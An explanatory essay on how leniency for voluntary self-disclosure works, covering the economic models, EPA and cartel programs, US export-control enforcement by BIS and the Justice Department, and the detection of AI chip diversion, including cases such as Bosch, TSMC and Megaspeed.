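# Voluntary self-disclosure and leniency: from US export enforcement to AI chips and AI incidents

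## Why would a regulator reduce penalties for companies that report themselves?

A company makes a voluntary self-disclosure when it tells the authorities that it may have broken the law, before they learn of the violation from another source. Many regulators offer leniency in return (a smaller punishment or none), usually on condition that the company also cooperates and fixes what went wrong. They do this because the company knows about a violation that the state has not discovered. A company that has shipped goods to a forbidden buyer has the emails and invoices that would prove it, while the government may have only an export filing that looks ordinary.

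This imbalance matters a good deal in US export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, controls exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations, cover advanced AI chips, among other things. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom exports require a license that the government often refuses. BIS can impose civil penalties, mainly monetary, on companies that break these rules. The National Security Division (NSD) of the Justice Department can also bring criminal charges, which can lead to a conviction and, for individuals, prison. Both BIS and NSD offer leniency to companies that report themselves. The reasoning behind this leniency comes from the economics of law enforcement, and much of the evidence comes from older programs for polluters and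 price-fixing cartels.

### When reporting pays

The standard model comes from *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994). It assumes that a violator knows what it has done and cares only about the expected cost. If the authorities have a probability p of finding the violation on their own and would then impose a fine F, staying silent costs the company pF on average. The company therefore reports only if the reduced fine, which it would pay for certain, is at most pF.

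Suppose a regulator halves a $10 million fine for a company that reports itself. Reporting then costs $5 million, and staying silent costs an average of p times $10 million, where p is the company's estimate of its chance of being caught. Reporting is cheaper only if p exceeds one half. A company that puts p at 30 percent expects to lose $3 million by staying silent, so it won't report. To get it to report, the regulator would have to cut the fine to $3 million, a discount of 70 percent. In general the discount has to be at least 1 − p, so the violations that are hardest to detect require the largest discounts.

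The government loses no deterrence by setting the reduced fine at exactly pF, the probability of being caught times the full fine. A company deciding whether to break the law faces the same expected fine as before, so the same companies break it. Enforcement costs less, however, because inspectors don't have to examine the companies that report. Suppose 100 companies in 1,000 violate a rule, inspectors examine one company in five, and each examination costs $50,000. Without self-reporting, the inspectors carry out 200 examinations for $10 million. If the 100 violators report, the inspectors examine only a fifth of the other 900, for $9 million. Kaplow and Shavell add a second gain where violators dislike risk, since those who report pay a known amount instead of risking a larger fine.

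Inspections still have to continue, though. In the model, the remaining 900 companies are all innocent and the examinations find no violations, but without them p would fall to zero and no one would have a reason to confess. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000), an evaluation of the US environmental program, likewise concludes that self-policing reduces inspection costs without eliminating them, because the threat has to stay credible. The government also has to process every confession, whereas without self-reporting it handles only the violators it catches. In the example above, self-reporting stops saving money once handling a case costs more than $12,500, which is a reason not to invite confessions to trivial offenses.

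Reducing fines for companies that report themselves could encourage violations. In the model, this depends on how far the regulator reduces the fine. With p at 30 percent and F at $10 million, a reduced fine of $3 million leaves deterrence unchanged. A reduced fine of $1 million weakens it, because a violation worth $2 million to the company becomes profitable.

That reply is sound, but it assumes that the regulator knows p and that p is about the same for every company. Under a flat 50 percent discount, a company with an 80 percent chance of detection reports and pays $5 million instead of an expected $8 million, while a company with a 20 percent chance stays silent because it expects to pay only $2 million. The discount therefore goes to the violators the authorities were most likely to catch anyway. Kaplow and Shavell propose making the reduction large when investigators have little evidence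 and small once they have built a case. They also list reasons why some violators never report: the discount may be too small, they may underestimate the risk or not know that they broke the law, or they may know that detection is unlikely in their own case. They thought that reductions in practice were often too small.

A company deciding whether to report faces other costs besides the two fines. The table below adds these to the example one at a time, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The amounts are illustrative. The threshold is the company's cost if it reports divided by its cost if it is detected.

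| Assumption added | Cost of reporting | Cost if the authorities find the violation | Reporting pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million fine, halved for disclosure | $5 million | $10 million | 50% |
| Lawyers and an internal inquiry add $1 million to the cost of reporting | $6 million | $10 million | 60% |
| Concealment adds $5 million to the full fine | $6 million | $15 million | 40% |
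| Prosecutors seek another $5 million, but spare companies that report | $6 million | $20 million | 30% |
| Customers cancel $4 million of business after a report | $10 million | $20 million | 50% |

Criminal exposure can lower or raise the threshold. It lowers the threshold if disclosure removes it, as in the table. If a report to the civil agency leaves prosecutors free to act, the company has to count some of that risk against reporting, and the threshold rises. Lost business also matters less if customers would leave after detection too, in which case the threshold in the last row would be about 42 percent. Some evidence suggests that publicity hurts companies regardless of guilt. Today's General Counsel (2019), in *Moral*, described research on investigations by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, between 2002 and 2005. Companies that disclosed an investigation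 saw their share prices fall, and often fired their chief executives, even when the investigation cleared them. The parallel is loose because those companies were disclosing an inquiry, not confessing to an offense, but a regulator cannot waive that kind of loss as it can a fine.

### The cost of looking

Kaplow and Shavell assume that the violator knows what it did, but a large company often doesn't know about a violation because the employee who committed it, such as a salesman or a plant manager, has every reason to hide it. Someone has to look for the violation, and looking can backfire. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) analyzes this problem for a company that is liable for whatever its employees do.

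In their example, five employees of a company that does no monitoring break the law, and the authorities detect each violation with probability 1/5. If the fine for each detected violation is F, the company's expected liability is 5 × 1/5 × F, or F. Monitoring deters two of the five employees, but it also produces recordings and reports that investigators can obtain, which raises the probability of detecting each of the other three violations to 1/2. The expected liability is then 3 × 1/2 × F, or 1.5F, and the company must also pay for the monitoring, so it is better off not monitoring. Raising the fine doesn't help, because both expected liabilities rise in proportion.

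Leniency can reverse the result if it is large enough. Suppose the company reports every violation that comes to light under monitoring and pays half the usual fine on each. Its expected liability falls to 0.75F, and monitoring saves money as long as it costs less than a quarter of F. With a discount of less than a third, monitoring would not save money in this example even if it were free. So a discount big enough to make a company report violations it already knows about may still be too small to make it look for others.

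Arlen and Kraakman favor high penalties, reduced for companies that monitor, investigate and report. Even those companies would pay a substantial penalty, equal to the harm done divided by the probability of detection. If a company could escape all liability by behaving responsibly, it would no longer bear the harm its business causes, and would do too much of the activity that causes it.

### What polluters disclosed

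The self-disclosure program that researchers have studied most closely is the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Audit Policy, which dates from 1995. It divides a fine into two parts. One recovers the money the company saved by breaking the rules, and the EPA collects it even if the company reports itself. The other, called the "gravity" part, is the punishment. If a company discloses a violation within 21 days and corrects it within 60, the EPA waives all of the gravity part if the company found the violation through systematic auditing, and 75 percent if it found the violation some other way. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm do not qualify.

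Companies used the EPA's Audit Policy mostly for minor violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, containing about 3,400 violations, with the EPA's ordinary enforcement cases from the same years. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 percent of the self-disclosed violations and 17 percent of those the EPA found by its standard methods. Because a reporting failure can be more serious than a leak, they also compared fines before any reduction for disclosure. The average was $5,674 per violation under the Audit Policy, compared with $17,800 in the agency's administrative cases and $527,236 in the civil courts.

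The reporting threshold partly explains this. Under the Audit Policy, the reduced fine is whatever the company saved by its violation, and a paperwork violation saves very little. The telephone company GTE disclosed that it had failed to notify authorities of batteries containing sulfuric acid at 229 sites. It still owed the $52,264 it had saved, but the EPA waived $2.38 million. Reporting therefore made financial sense if GTE thought its chance of detection was above about 2 percent. A factory that has avoided buying expensive pollution equipment might owe half the full fine or more after confessing, so it would need to expect a correspondingly high chance of detection.

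Pfaff and Sanchirico offer other explanations that their data cannot rule out. Paperwork failures may be easier to find. Companies may disclose small violations to draw attention away from large ones, or may fear that admitting to illegal emissions will invite private lawsuits. The EPA also caused part of the pattern by excluding, from the start, violations that caused serious harm. Still, the comparison suggests that the number of disclosures is a poor measure of a program's success.

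The evidence on whether companies behaved better afterwards is more encouraging. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Nearly 3,500 facilities of all kinds had disclosed violations under the Audit Policy between 1997 and 2003. The study measured toxic releases from abnormal events such as tank ruptures and spills, which are a better test of behavior than further paperwork. On average, these events declined at facilities that had disclosed, and regulators inspected those facilities less. Both effects were strong among facilities with clean records, but Toffel and Short found neither among facilities with poor records. Toffel and Short (2011), a version published under the same main title, again concluded that regulators used self-reports to identify companies that policed themselves effectively. However, facilities chose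 whether to disclose, so some of the improvement may reflect the kind of manager who discloses rather than the effect of leniency.

Stafford's *The consequences of environmental self-policing* (2007), which used hazardous-waste data, also found that disclosure lowered the chance of a later inspection, but unlike the previous study, it found a larger effect for facilities with poor records. If that is right, a bad actor can somewhat reduce the scrutiny it faces by disclosing a minor violation. The two studies cover different laws, which may explain the different results.

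The model also predicts that companies will disclose more when they fear detection more. Stafford found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), a study of how enforcement affects the decision to self-police, Toffel and Short found that regulators had to spend substantial enforcement resources to get companies to take part. *Corporate self-policing and the environment*, however, compared all 551 companies that used the Audit Policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that did not, and found no sign that inspections or enforcement increased disclosure. But the comparison group consisted of companies that the authorities had caught breaking environmental law in the same period. These companies had probably been inspected more than most, which would tend to hide any effect of inspections. Overall, the evidence supports the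 model's prediction, though not overwhelmingly.

### Cartels and the race to confess

Competition authorities have also used leniency against cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices. US policy guarantees that the first company to confess will escape criminal prosecution, and the European Union has a similar program. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of a European truck cartel that the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016. The manufacturer MAN had revealed the cartel and received full immunity, which saved it about €1.2 billion. Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco received smaller reductions that depended on when and how much they cooperated.

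These offenses are serious and the sums are very large, unlike most of what polluters disclosed. The number of confessions does not show whether cartels have become rarer, since more confessions could mean better detection or more cartels, and no one can count the hidden ones. But a cartel member might confess when a polluter would not, because its chance of being caught includes the chance that a partner confesses. Suppose that the authorities have a 10 percent chance of finding the cartel unaided, and that each member sees a 60 percent chance that one of the others will confess. The probability of exposure is then 1 − (0.9 × 0.4), or 64 percent. Only the first member to confess gets immunity, so waiting is also risky, and it is riskier when the other members have the same fear.

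A company that broke the law alone has no partner who might report first. Its chance of being caught, p, stays at 10 percent, so a 50 percent discount is far too small to make reporting worthwhile. It can also prepare a report and file it only if investigators seem to be getting close, which is why the timing conditions in leniency programs matter so much. Employees, shippers or customers may know what happened, and a government can restore some of the pressure to report by rewarding whistleblowers among them. Otherwise, the government has to rely on its own investigators to make the company fear detection.

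## What does a US exporter gain by disclosing a violation?

An exporter that discloses a violation to BIS in time can halve the starting amount BIS uses to calculate the civil penalty. If the violation might also be a crime, disclosing it to NSD can spare the company prosecution. The two agencies have separate rules, and a disclosure that earns credit with one may earn none with the other.

### Disclosing to BIS

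Under section 764.5 of the Export Administration Regulations, the *Voluntary self-disclosure* rule of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a disclosure comes too late if any US agency has already learned substantially the same information from another source and opened an inquiry into it. A tip that nobody has followed up does not disqualify the company, but the company usually cannot know whether an inquiry has begun. Senior management must also have authorized the disclosure, so an employee who goes to BIS alone earns no credit for the employer.

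Since 2022 BIS has handled minor and significant violations differently. A minor violation, such as a trivial mistake in an export filing or the loss of records in a flood, has no aggravating factors. The company sends a short account and can combine a quarter's minor violations into one submission. BIS generally closes the matter within 60 days, with either no action or a warning letter. This reduces the work of processing minor disclosures.

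For a significant violation, the company sends a brief first notice as soon as possible after discovering it. The company then has 180 days to deliver a full account, with the names of everyone involved, the value of the goods and the supporting documents. BIS recommends that the company review the previous five years of exports. If the company meets the deadline, BIS treats everything in the full account as disclosed on the date of the first notice, even violations that the notice did not mention. A company can therefore secure an early disclosure date before it knows how bad the problem is. Any violation that its review misses earns no credit, so it has a reason to review thoroughly.

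Staying silent can also prevent a company from legally servicing what it sold. The regulations forbid anyone to service, finance or resell goods they know were exported illegally. A company that discovers it sold a machine illegally and keeps repairing it may commit a new violation with each repair. It can ask BIS for permission to continue, but only by disclosing the violation.

Until 2023, a company that found a violation and didn't disclose it lost only the penalty reduction it could have received for disclosing. In April 2023, Matthew Axelrod, then the assistant secretary of commerce for export enforcement, announced that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), a BIS rule that took effect on September 16, 2024, added this policy to the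 regulations. BIS argued that not disclosing can make the harm worse, because the government loses the chance to limit the damage to national security.

The change applies only to a company that has found a violation. A company that never looks for violations never decides to hide one, so the rule makes looking somewhat riskier, the problem Arlen and Kraakman described. BIS partly counters this because it considers the quality of a company's compliance program and can hold ignored warning signs against a company that should have known. But these factors matter only once BIS has found the violation.

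The 2024 rule also gives companies a reason to report each other. If a company's tip about someone else's conduct leads to an enforcement action, BIS can count the tip in that company's favor when settling a later case against it. A violator therefore also runs the risk that a competitor or supplier will report it.

### The base penalty

BIS sets a civil penalty by adjusting a base amount for aggravating and mitigating factors. The base amount depends on whether the company disclosed the violation and whether the case is egregious. The director of the Office of Export Enforcement decides if a case is egregious, based mainly on whether the violation was willful or reckless, whether managers knew about it, and how much it harmed national security or foreign policy.

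In egregious cases the base penalty also depends on the statutory maximum, which is the greater of twice the transaction's value and a fixed sum that rises with inflation. David Peters, Axelrod's successor, put the fixed sum at about $374,000 per violation in remarks published in the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. For a single illegal shipment worth $10 million, the maximum is therefore $20 million, and the four base penalties are as follows.

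| | Company disclosed | Company did not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to $5 million (half the transaction value) | Up to $10 million (the transaction value) |
| Egregious | Up to $10 million (half the statutory maximum) | Up to $20 million (the statutory maximum) |

Disclosure halves the base penalty in both rows, so on these figures alone a company should again report if the chance of being caught is above 50 percent. That threshold falls if disclosure also makes BIS less likely to find the case egregious. A company that expects a $5 million base if it reports and a $20 million base if BIS catches it should report if the chance of being caught is above 25 percent. That expectation is more reasonable now that deliberate silence is an aggravating factor. But BIS can still find a disclosed case egregious, and the company would then face a $10 million base, the same as if it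 had kept quiet and been caught in a non-egregious case.

The fixed sum matters more for small shipments. An illegal sale worth $50,000 has a base penalty of at most $25,000 if the company discloses it and BIS does not find it egregious. If BIS discovers the sale itself and finds it egregious, the base penalty can reach $374,000, more than seven times the value of the goods.

The 2024 rule changed penalties most for large transactions. Before it, the base penalty in a non-egregious case was capped at $125,000 if the company had disclosed the violation and $250,000 if it had not. Export Compliance Daily (2024) quoted Axelrod's complaint that the $250,000 cap would have applied "even if the transaction was a billion dollars". For a $100 million transaction, the base penalty can now reach $50 million with disclosure and $100 million without it.

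Disclosure still halves the penalty, but the incentive to disclose is now much stronger. Suppose that disclosing the $100 million violation costs $1 million in lawyers and internal inquiries. Under the old caps, the company would have spent $1.125 million, including the halved penalty, to avoid a penalty of $250,000. It would have lost money by disclosing even if detection were certain, so only the fear of an egregious finding or a prosecution could have justified it. Under the new rule, the company compares $51 million with $100 million, and disclosing saves money on average if the chance of detection is above 51 percent.

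The same increase in penalties makes silence more tempting for a company that thinks it will probably not be caught. At a 20 percent chance of detection, the expected saving from staying silent, excluding legal fees, rose from $75,000 to $30 million. The higher penalties therefore encourage disclosure only where BIS can make detection likely.

Peters has called the current maximum "not enough to punish and deter bad actors", and *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that pending legislation could raise fines further. A higher maximum might well deter violations. It would do less to encourage disclosure, because in egregious cases the base penalty for a company that discloses is half the maximum, however high that is, so the threshold would stay at 50 percent.

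A company also can't calculate its penalty in advance. The older guidelines attached percentages to some mitigating factors, such as up to 25 percent off for a first violation. BIS removed the percentages in 2024 because, in its view, companies had come to assume they were entitled to the reductions. The change gives BIS more freedom to fit the penalty to the case, but it makes the reward for reporting less certain. In less serious cases, BIS may ask for training and compliance improvements instead of money. It can also bar a company from exporting, which for some companies would be worse than a fine.

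### Avoiding prosecution

An export violation is a crime only if it is willful. Disclosure to BIS does not protect a company from prosecution. BIS can still refer the case to the Justice Department, and although BIS tells prosecutors about the disclosure, they decide how much weight to give it. Companies therefore also have to look at the Justice Department's policy.

That policy is now the Corporate Enforcement Policy (CEP), which the Department of Justice released on March 10, 2026. It covers all corporate crime except antitrust, and it replaced the separate policies of NSD and other parts of the department. According to the Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, prosecutors will issue a declination, a decision not to charge, if the company discloses the misconduct to an appropriate criminal component of the department, cooperates fully, fixes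 the problem promptly, and there are no aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its profits from the violation and compensate any victims. If there are aggravating circumstances, prosecutors may still decline the case but don't have to. Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions*, a law firm note, lists serious or pervasive misconduct, significant harm and recent repeat offenses as examples of aggravating circumstances.

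A company that cooperates and fixes the problem can still get a "near miss" resolution if it doesn't qualify for a declination because it reported in good faith but too late, or because of aggravating circumstances. Prosecutors normally offer such a company a non-prosecution agreement, which means they bring no charges as long as it keeps to the terms. The agreement lasts less than three years, involves no outside monitor, and takes 50 to 75 percent off the low end of the fine range in the federal sentencing guidelines. In all other cases prosecutors choose the outcome, and Corporate Compliance Insights' *Navigating Self-Reporting Under New CEP* puts the maximum reduction at 50 percent.

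NSD's first near miss shows how much timing matters. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) describes the case of Extreme Networks, whose Russian subsidiary had sold networking equipment to a maker of anti-aircraft missiles. Employees in Russia had hidden the customer's identity from the company's compliance staff. A whistleblower raised part of the problem internally in April 2022, and the company investigated. In October a journalist called with further information, and the company went to NSD days before the article appeared. NSD decided that disclosing in anticipation of press coverage was too late to earn a declination. The sales were worth less than $500,000. In October 2026 Extreme agreed to pay about $976,000 in fines and forfeited money, and $1.53 million to the Treasury's sanctions office. The agreement runs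 for three years, slightly longer than the policy's usual limit.

Under the CEP, a company can still qualify for a declination if an employee reports misconduct both internally and to the Justice Department, provided that the company reports itself within 120 days of the internal report. A company that receives an internal complaint can't be sure that the employee hasn't also gone to the government, so it has a reason to report within that time, much as a cartel member has a reason to confess before its partners do.

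NSD's earlier policy, last updated in 2024, was less generous. According to Steptoe, a company that met all its conditions could expect a non-prosecution agreement with no criminal fine, whereas the CEP makes a declination the normal result. Declinations were rare under the earlier policy. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Rare Declinations DOJ National Security Division Benefits Voluntary Disclosure* counted one for a NASA contractor in 2025 as only the second.

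### Is it enough to tell BIS?

Many companies would prefer to tell only BIS, especially when they believe a violation was an honest mistake. NSD's earlier policy gave them no credit with prosecutors for doing so. Legal commentaries on the CEP differ in emphasis. *New DOJ corporate enforcement and voluntary disclosure policy brings uniformity*, from the law firm Wiley, stresses that the first disclosure must go to the Justice Department, and quotes the policy's statement that disclosures to regulators "generally do not qualify". National Law Review presents the policy as a relaxation that permits some disclosures to regulators alone. Covington notes that credit "may be available" for such disclosures if they are made in good faith.

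These readings are compatible. Gibson Dunn's *Key Takeaways from DOJ First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) explains that a disclosure to BIS alone normally brings a company no benefit from prosecutors, though they have discretion to make an exception. By contrast, a company that reports in good faith to the wrong part of the Justice Department does qualify under the policy if the case later reaches the right part.

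A company can't rely on an exception that depends on a prosecutor's judgment, especially at the start, when it has to choose which agencies to tell and may not yet know whether anyone acted willfully. If it tells only BIS and then finds an email showing that a sales manager knew the law, it may have lost the presumption of a declination. If it tells NSD about what turns out to be a mistake, it has brought prosecutors into a civil matter. For a violation of any size with signs of intent, disclosing to both agencies at the same time looks like the safer choice.

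### What Bosch paid

The German engineering company Robert Bosch disclosed to both, and in June 2026 it received NSD's first declination under the CEP. The Department of Justice (2026) gave its reasons in a letter to Bosch's lawyers. From September 2020 to September 2024, two non-US Bosch subsidiaries sold more than $70 million worth of sensors and software without a license to Huawei, a Chinese technology company on the Entity List. Bosch made the products abroad, but the Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US controls to some foreign goods that depend on US technology or software. Bosch's compliance staff did not understand the rule well enough to give accurate advice, and the company missed the issue several times when other companies raised it. Bosch made $11,430,098 in pre-tax profit on the sales.

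Bosch reported itself to NSD and BIS while its internal investigation was still under way, and later added 66 people to its trade compliance staff. NSD declined to prosecute on condition that Bosch give up the $11.43 million. It cited the disclosure, Bosch's cooperation, the larger compliance staff and the penalty that BIS was about to impose.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) reports a penalty of $36,184,680 on sales valued at $72,369,361. That is exactly half, the highest base penalty for a disclosed violation that is not egregious. The announcement does not name the violation's category, but the amount suggests that Bosch's cooperation and new staff did not bring the penalty below the base. A company that discloses can still pay more than half. Troutman Pepper Locke noted that the engineering company Exyte disclosed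 its violations and paid $1.5 million on about $2.8 million of transactions.

The two agencies avoided charging Bosch twice. NSD counted $7,829,069 of the BIS penalty towards the $11.43 million disgorgement, which left about $3.6 million to pay, and BIS suspended about $3.6 million of its penalty in return. Bosch's total bill was therefore roughly $36.2 million, about three times its profit and the same as BIS alone would have charged.

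If BIS had discovered the sales itself, the base penalty could have reached $72.4 million, or $144.7 million in an egregious case. On those figures, before counting any criminal fine, disclosure made financial sense for Bosch if it thought the chance of detection was above 50 percent, or above 25 percent in an egregious case. Several outside companies had already noticed that the rule might apply, and any of them could have told BIS, so Bosch had more reason to fear detection than a company whose violation is known only to its own staff.

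The value of the declination is harder to judge. Bosch maintained that its mistakes were not willful, and NSD decided not to investigate further, so NSD may have given up a case it could not have won. The decision offers a clue to how NSD will interpret the new policy. Covington had asked whether NSD would still treat significant profit and the threat to national security as aggravating factors, as it did under its earlier policy. The Department of Justice's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* reports that NSD found no aggravating circumstances in four years of sales to Huawei at a profit of $11.4 million. By contrast, the first declination under the earlier policy went to the biochemical supplier MilliporeSigma in 2024, after an employee had helped send its products to China under false paperwork.

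Neither the Bosch letter nor the agreement with Extreme Networks protects any individual at the company from prosecution. Senior managers have to authorize a disclosure to BIS, and if they took part in the violation, a report that saves the company money could send them to prison. The standard model leaves out this conflict, so it will overestimate how often such a company reports.

### Have companies disclosed more?

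Few figures are available. In 2023, *Axelrod Clarifies Self Disclosure Policy*, from the trade newsletter WTTL, reported that BIS had seen no material change in the number of disclosures since it introduced the fast track for minor violations in June 2022. In September 2024, WTTL's *Voluntary Self Disclosure Changes Codified* reported that disclosures of significant violations were nearly 30 percent higher in the twelve months after BIS announced its policy changes than in the twelve months before. Tips from industry that produced usable leads rose by nearly 20 percent.

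BIS wanted more disclosures of significant violations and got them, but the timing is weak evidence that its policies caused the increase. BIS announced the policies in several memos between 2022 and 2024, and it is unclear which memo to measure the increase from. The United States also imposed sweeping new controls on Russia and on advanced chips in 2022, so companies had more violations to report. Some of the increase may be minor violations disclosed as significant ones, since BIS asks companies that are unsure whether a violation is minor to use the procedure for significant violations.

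The comparison also predates the 2026 CEP and the September 2024 removal of the penalty caps, the two changes that most affected what a company stands to gain. No comparable counts for 2025 or 2026 appear to be public.

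## Would the same incentives bring AI chip violations to light?

Companies in the semiconductor industry have disclosed export violations for years, and BIS fined several of them anyway. The table compares the fines with the value of the illegal transactions. The figures for the three companies that disclosed come from Troutman Pepper Locke. The hard-drive maker Seagate reportedly did not disclose.

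| Company | Disclosed? | Violation | Transaction value | Penalty | Penalty as share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | Yes | Wafers sent to a Chinese company on the Entity List | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 3% |
| Integra Technologies | Yes | Transistors and related products sent to Russia | $6.67 million | $3.3 million | 49% |
| Exyte | Yes | Factory equipment supplied to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC | $2.8 million | $1.5 million | 54% |
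| Seagate | Reportedly not | Hard drives sold to Huawei | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% |

Seagate paid a smaller share than Integra or Exyte, so by this measure not disclosing looks cheaper. But disclosing looks cheaper when we compare total amounts, because Applied Materials, a maker of chipmaking equipment that also reportedly did not disclose, paid about $252 million, nearly fifty times what the three disclosing companies paid combined.

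Neither comparison tests whether disclosing saves a company money, because the cases differ in too many other ways. GlobalFoundries and Integra both disclosed and cooperated, yet one paid 3 percent and the other 49 percent, so something other than disclosure must explain the difference. The sample is also skewed, because BIS publishes its penalties but mostly does not publish the disclosures it closes with a warning letter or no action. According to Troutman Pepper Locke, nearly all disclosures have ended that way. If one disclosure in ten led to a fine of half the transaction value, disclosing would cost an average of 5 percent of that value, before legal fees. A company that would pay the full value if caught would then expect to save money by disclosing whenever it put its chance of detection above 5 percent.

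Companies have to believe those odds, though. Troutman Pepper Locke warns that if the government punishes disclosures more aggressively, companies may prefer to deal with violations internally. BIS responded in its 2024 rule that it prefers non-monetary penalties for lower-value violations with few aggravating factors. That preference does little for a company that sells AI chips. Fines on disclosing companies have clustered in cases involving semiconductors, Russia or parties on the Entity List, and a large shipment of AI chips to China would be neither low in value nor minor. Such a company should expect a fine even if it discloses. It can still gain the halved base penalty and, if the violation might be criminal, a chance of a declination like the one Bosch received.

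### What each company can know

A company can disclose only the violations it knows about. An AI chip passes from a designer such as Nvidia to a foundry that manufactures it, then to a server maker, often through a reseller, and finally to a data center. Diversion, the movement of a chip to a forbidden user or country after a sale that looked lawful, tends to happen near the end of this chain. In *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, Grunewald (2025) argues that neither BIS nor the exporters can fully see where chips end up or who owns them. He attributes this partly to the law. Exporters face criminal penalties only for willful violations, and BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil ones without evidence that the company knew. A company is therefore safer in one respect if it doesn't investigate its customers, which is the same problem Arlen and Kraakman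 describe.

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, has raised this question about Nvidia. AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware that the United States restricts from sale to China. The Commerce Department began examining the company in 2024 after its own monitoring raised concerns, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). US authorities say that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation but had announced no charges by December 1, 2026. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that prosecutors regard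 Nvidia as a witness.

In November, fifteen national security and AI policy experts asked the department to scrutinize Nvidia more closely. In their letter, described in *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026), they asked whether Nvidia kept selling to customers after receiving evidence of diversion, or "deliberately blinded itself to export control violations". No one has established that it did either. But any supplier in that position has weak reasons to investigate. If it investigates a large customer, it may have to give up the sales, and it acquires knowledge that BIS could later use against it. If the original sale was lawful, the supplier may also have no violation of its own to disclose, only a tip about someone else. Since 2024, BIS has credited such tips against later penalties, but that gives little incentive to a company that expects no later penalty.

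A foundry knows more about the chip because it holds the design, but it may not know who the customer is buying for. *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside a processor, from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. They were enough for over a million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors. One customer under suspicion, the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, denied doing business with Huawei. The violation came to light when TechInsights, an independent research firm, took apart a Huawei processor and concluded that TSMC had made the silicon. TechInsights told TSMC, which told the US authorities. By then, Grunewald notes, millions of chips had gone to China.

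TSMC's report is what the standard model predicts, but it is weak evidence for leniency. After TechInsights' finding, TSMC had to assume that the authorities would soon learn of it too, so even a small discount would have made reporting worthwhile. There could also be a dispute over whether TSMC reported in time, since NSD decided that Extreme Networks had come forward too late when the company disclosed just before a news article. Reuters reported in 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of more than $1 billion. An IAPS brief written after December 2025 still described a fine as a possibility, and BIS does not appear to have announced a settlement.

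At a server maker, the people who know about a crime may be the ones committing it. In March 2026, federal prosecutors brought an indictment over the diversion of servers built by Supermicro, a California company, alleging that insiders had deceived its compliance staff. If that is true, the compliance staff had little to disclose, and the insiders had no reason to disclose what they knew, because leniency for a company does not protect the individuals who took part.

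Resellers are often best placed to know about diversion and have the least to gain from reporting it. Grunewald notes that AI chip smuggling seems to involve many small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. If a reseller with $2 million in assets diverts $100 million worth of servers, the maximum civil penalty is $200 million, and disclosure would cut the base penalty to $100 million in an egregious case. The reseller would lose its $2 million either way, so the discount is worth nothing to it. A deliberate smuggler who disclosed would also have to give up the business and might go to prison.

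Data centers can see who is using their chips, but until recently they often had no violation to report. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export. US export controls therefore did not stop a data center abroad from giving a Chinese company remote access to chips the company could not have bought, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

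### Paying insiders to report

Outsiders or the government uncovered the TSMC and Megaspeed cases. In early 2025, an anonymous tip led Singapore to arrest three people over servers worth $390 million. These are only the public cases, and others may have been disclosed privately. Still, they suggest that more violations would come to light if more people who know about them had a reason to report them.

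The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed on May 20, 2026, would pay a whistleblower whose original information led to a fine 10 to 30 percent of the money collected (Congressional Record, 2026). Foreign citizens would qualify and could report anonymously, although BIS might require a name before paying. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, to open a formal investigation. A whistleblower who suffered retaliation could sue for reinstatement and double back pay.

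The Senate vote was unanimous, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). A House committee had reported out a companion bill in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The legislation was pending in the House on June 11, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), and there is no sign of a House vote since.

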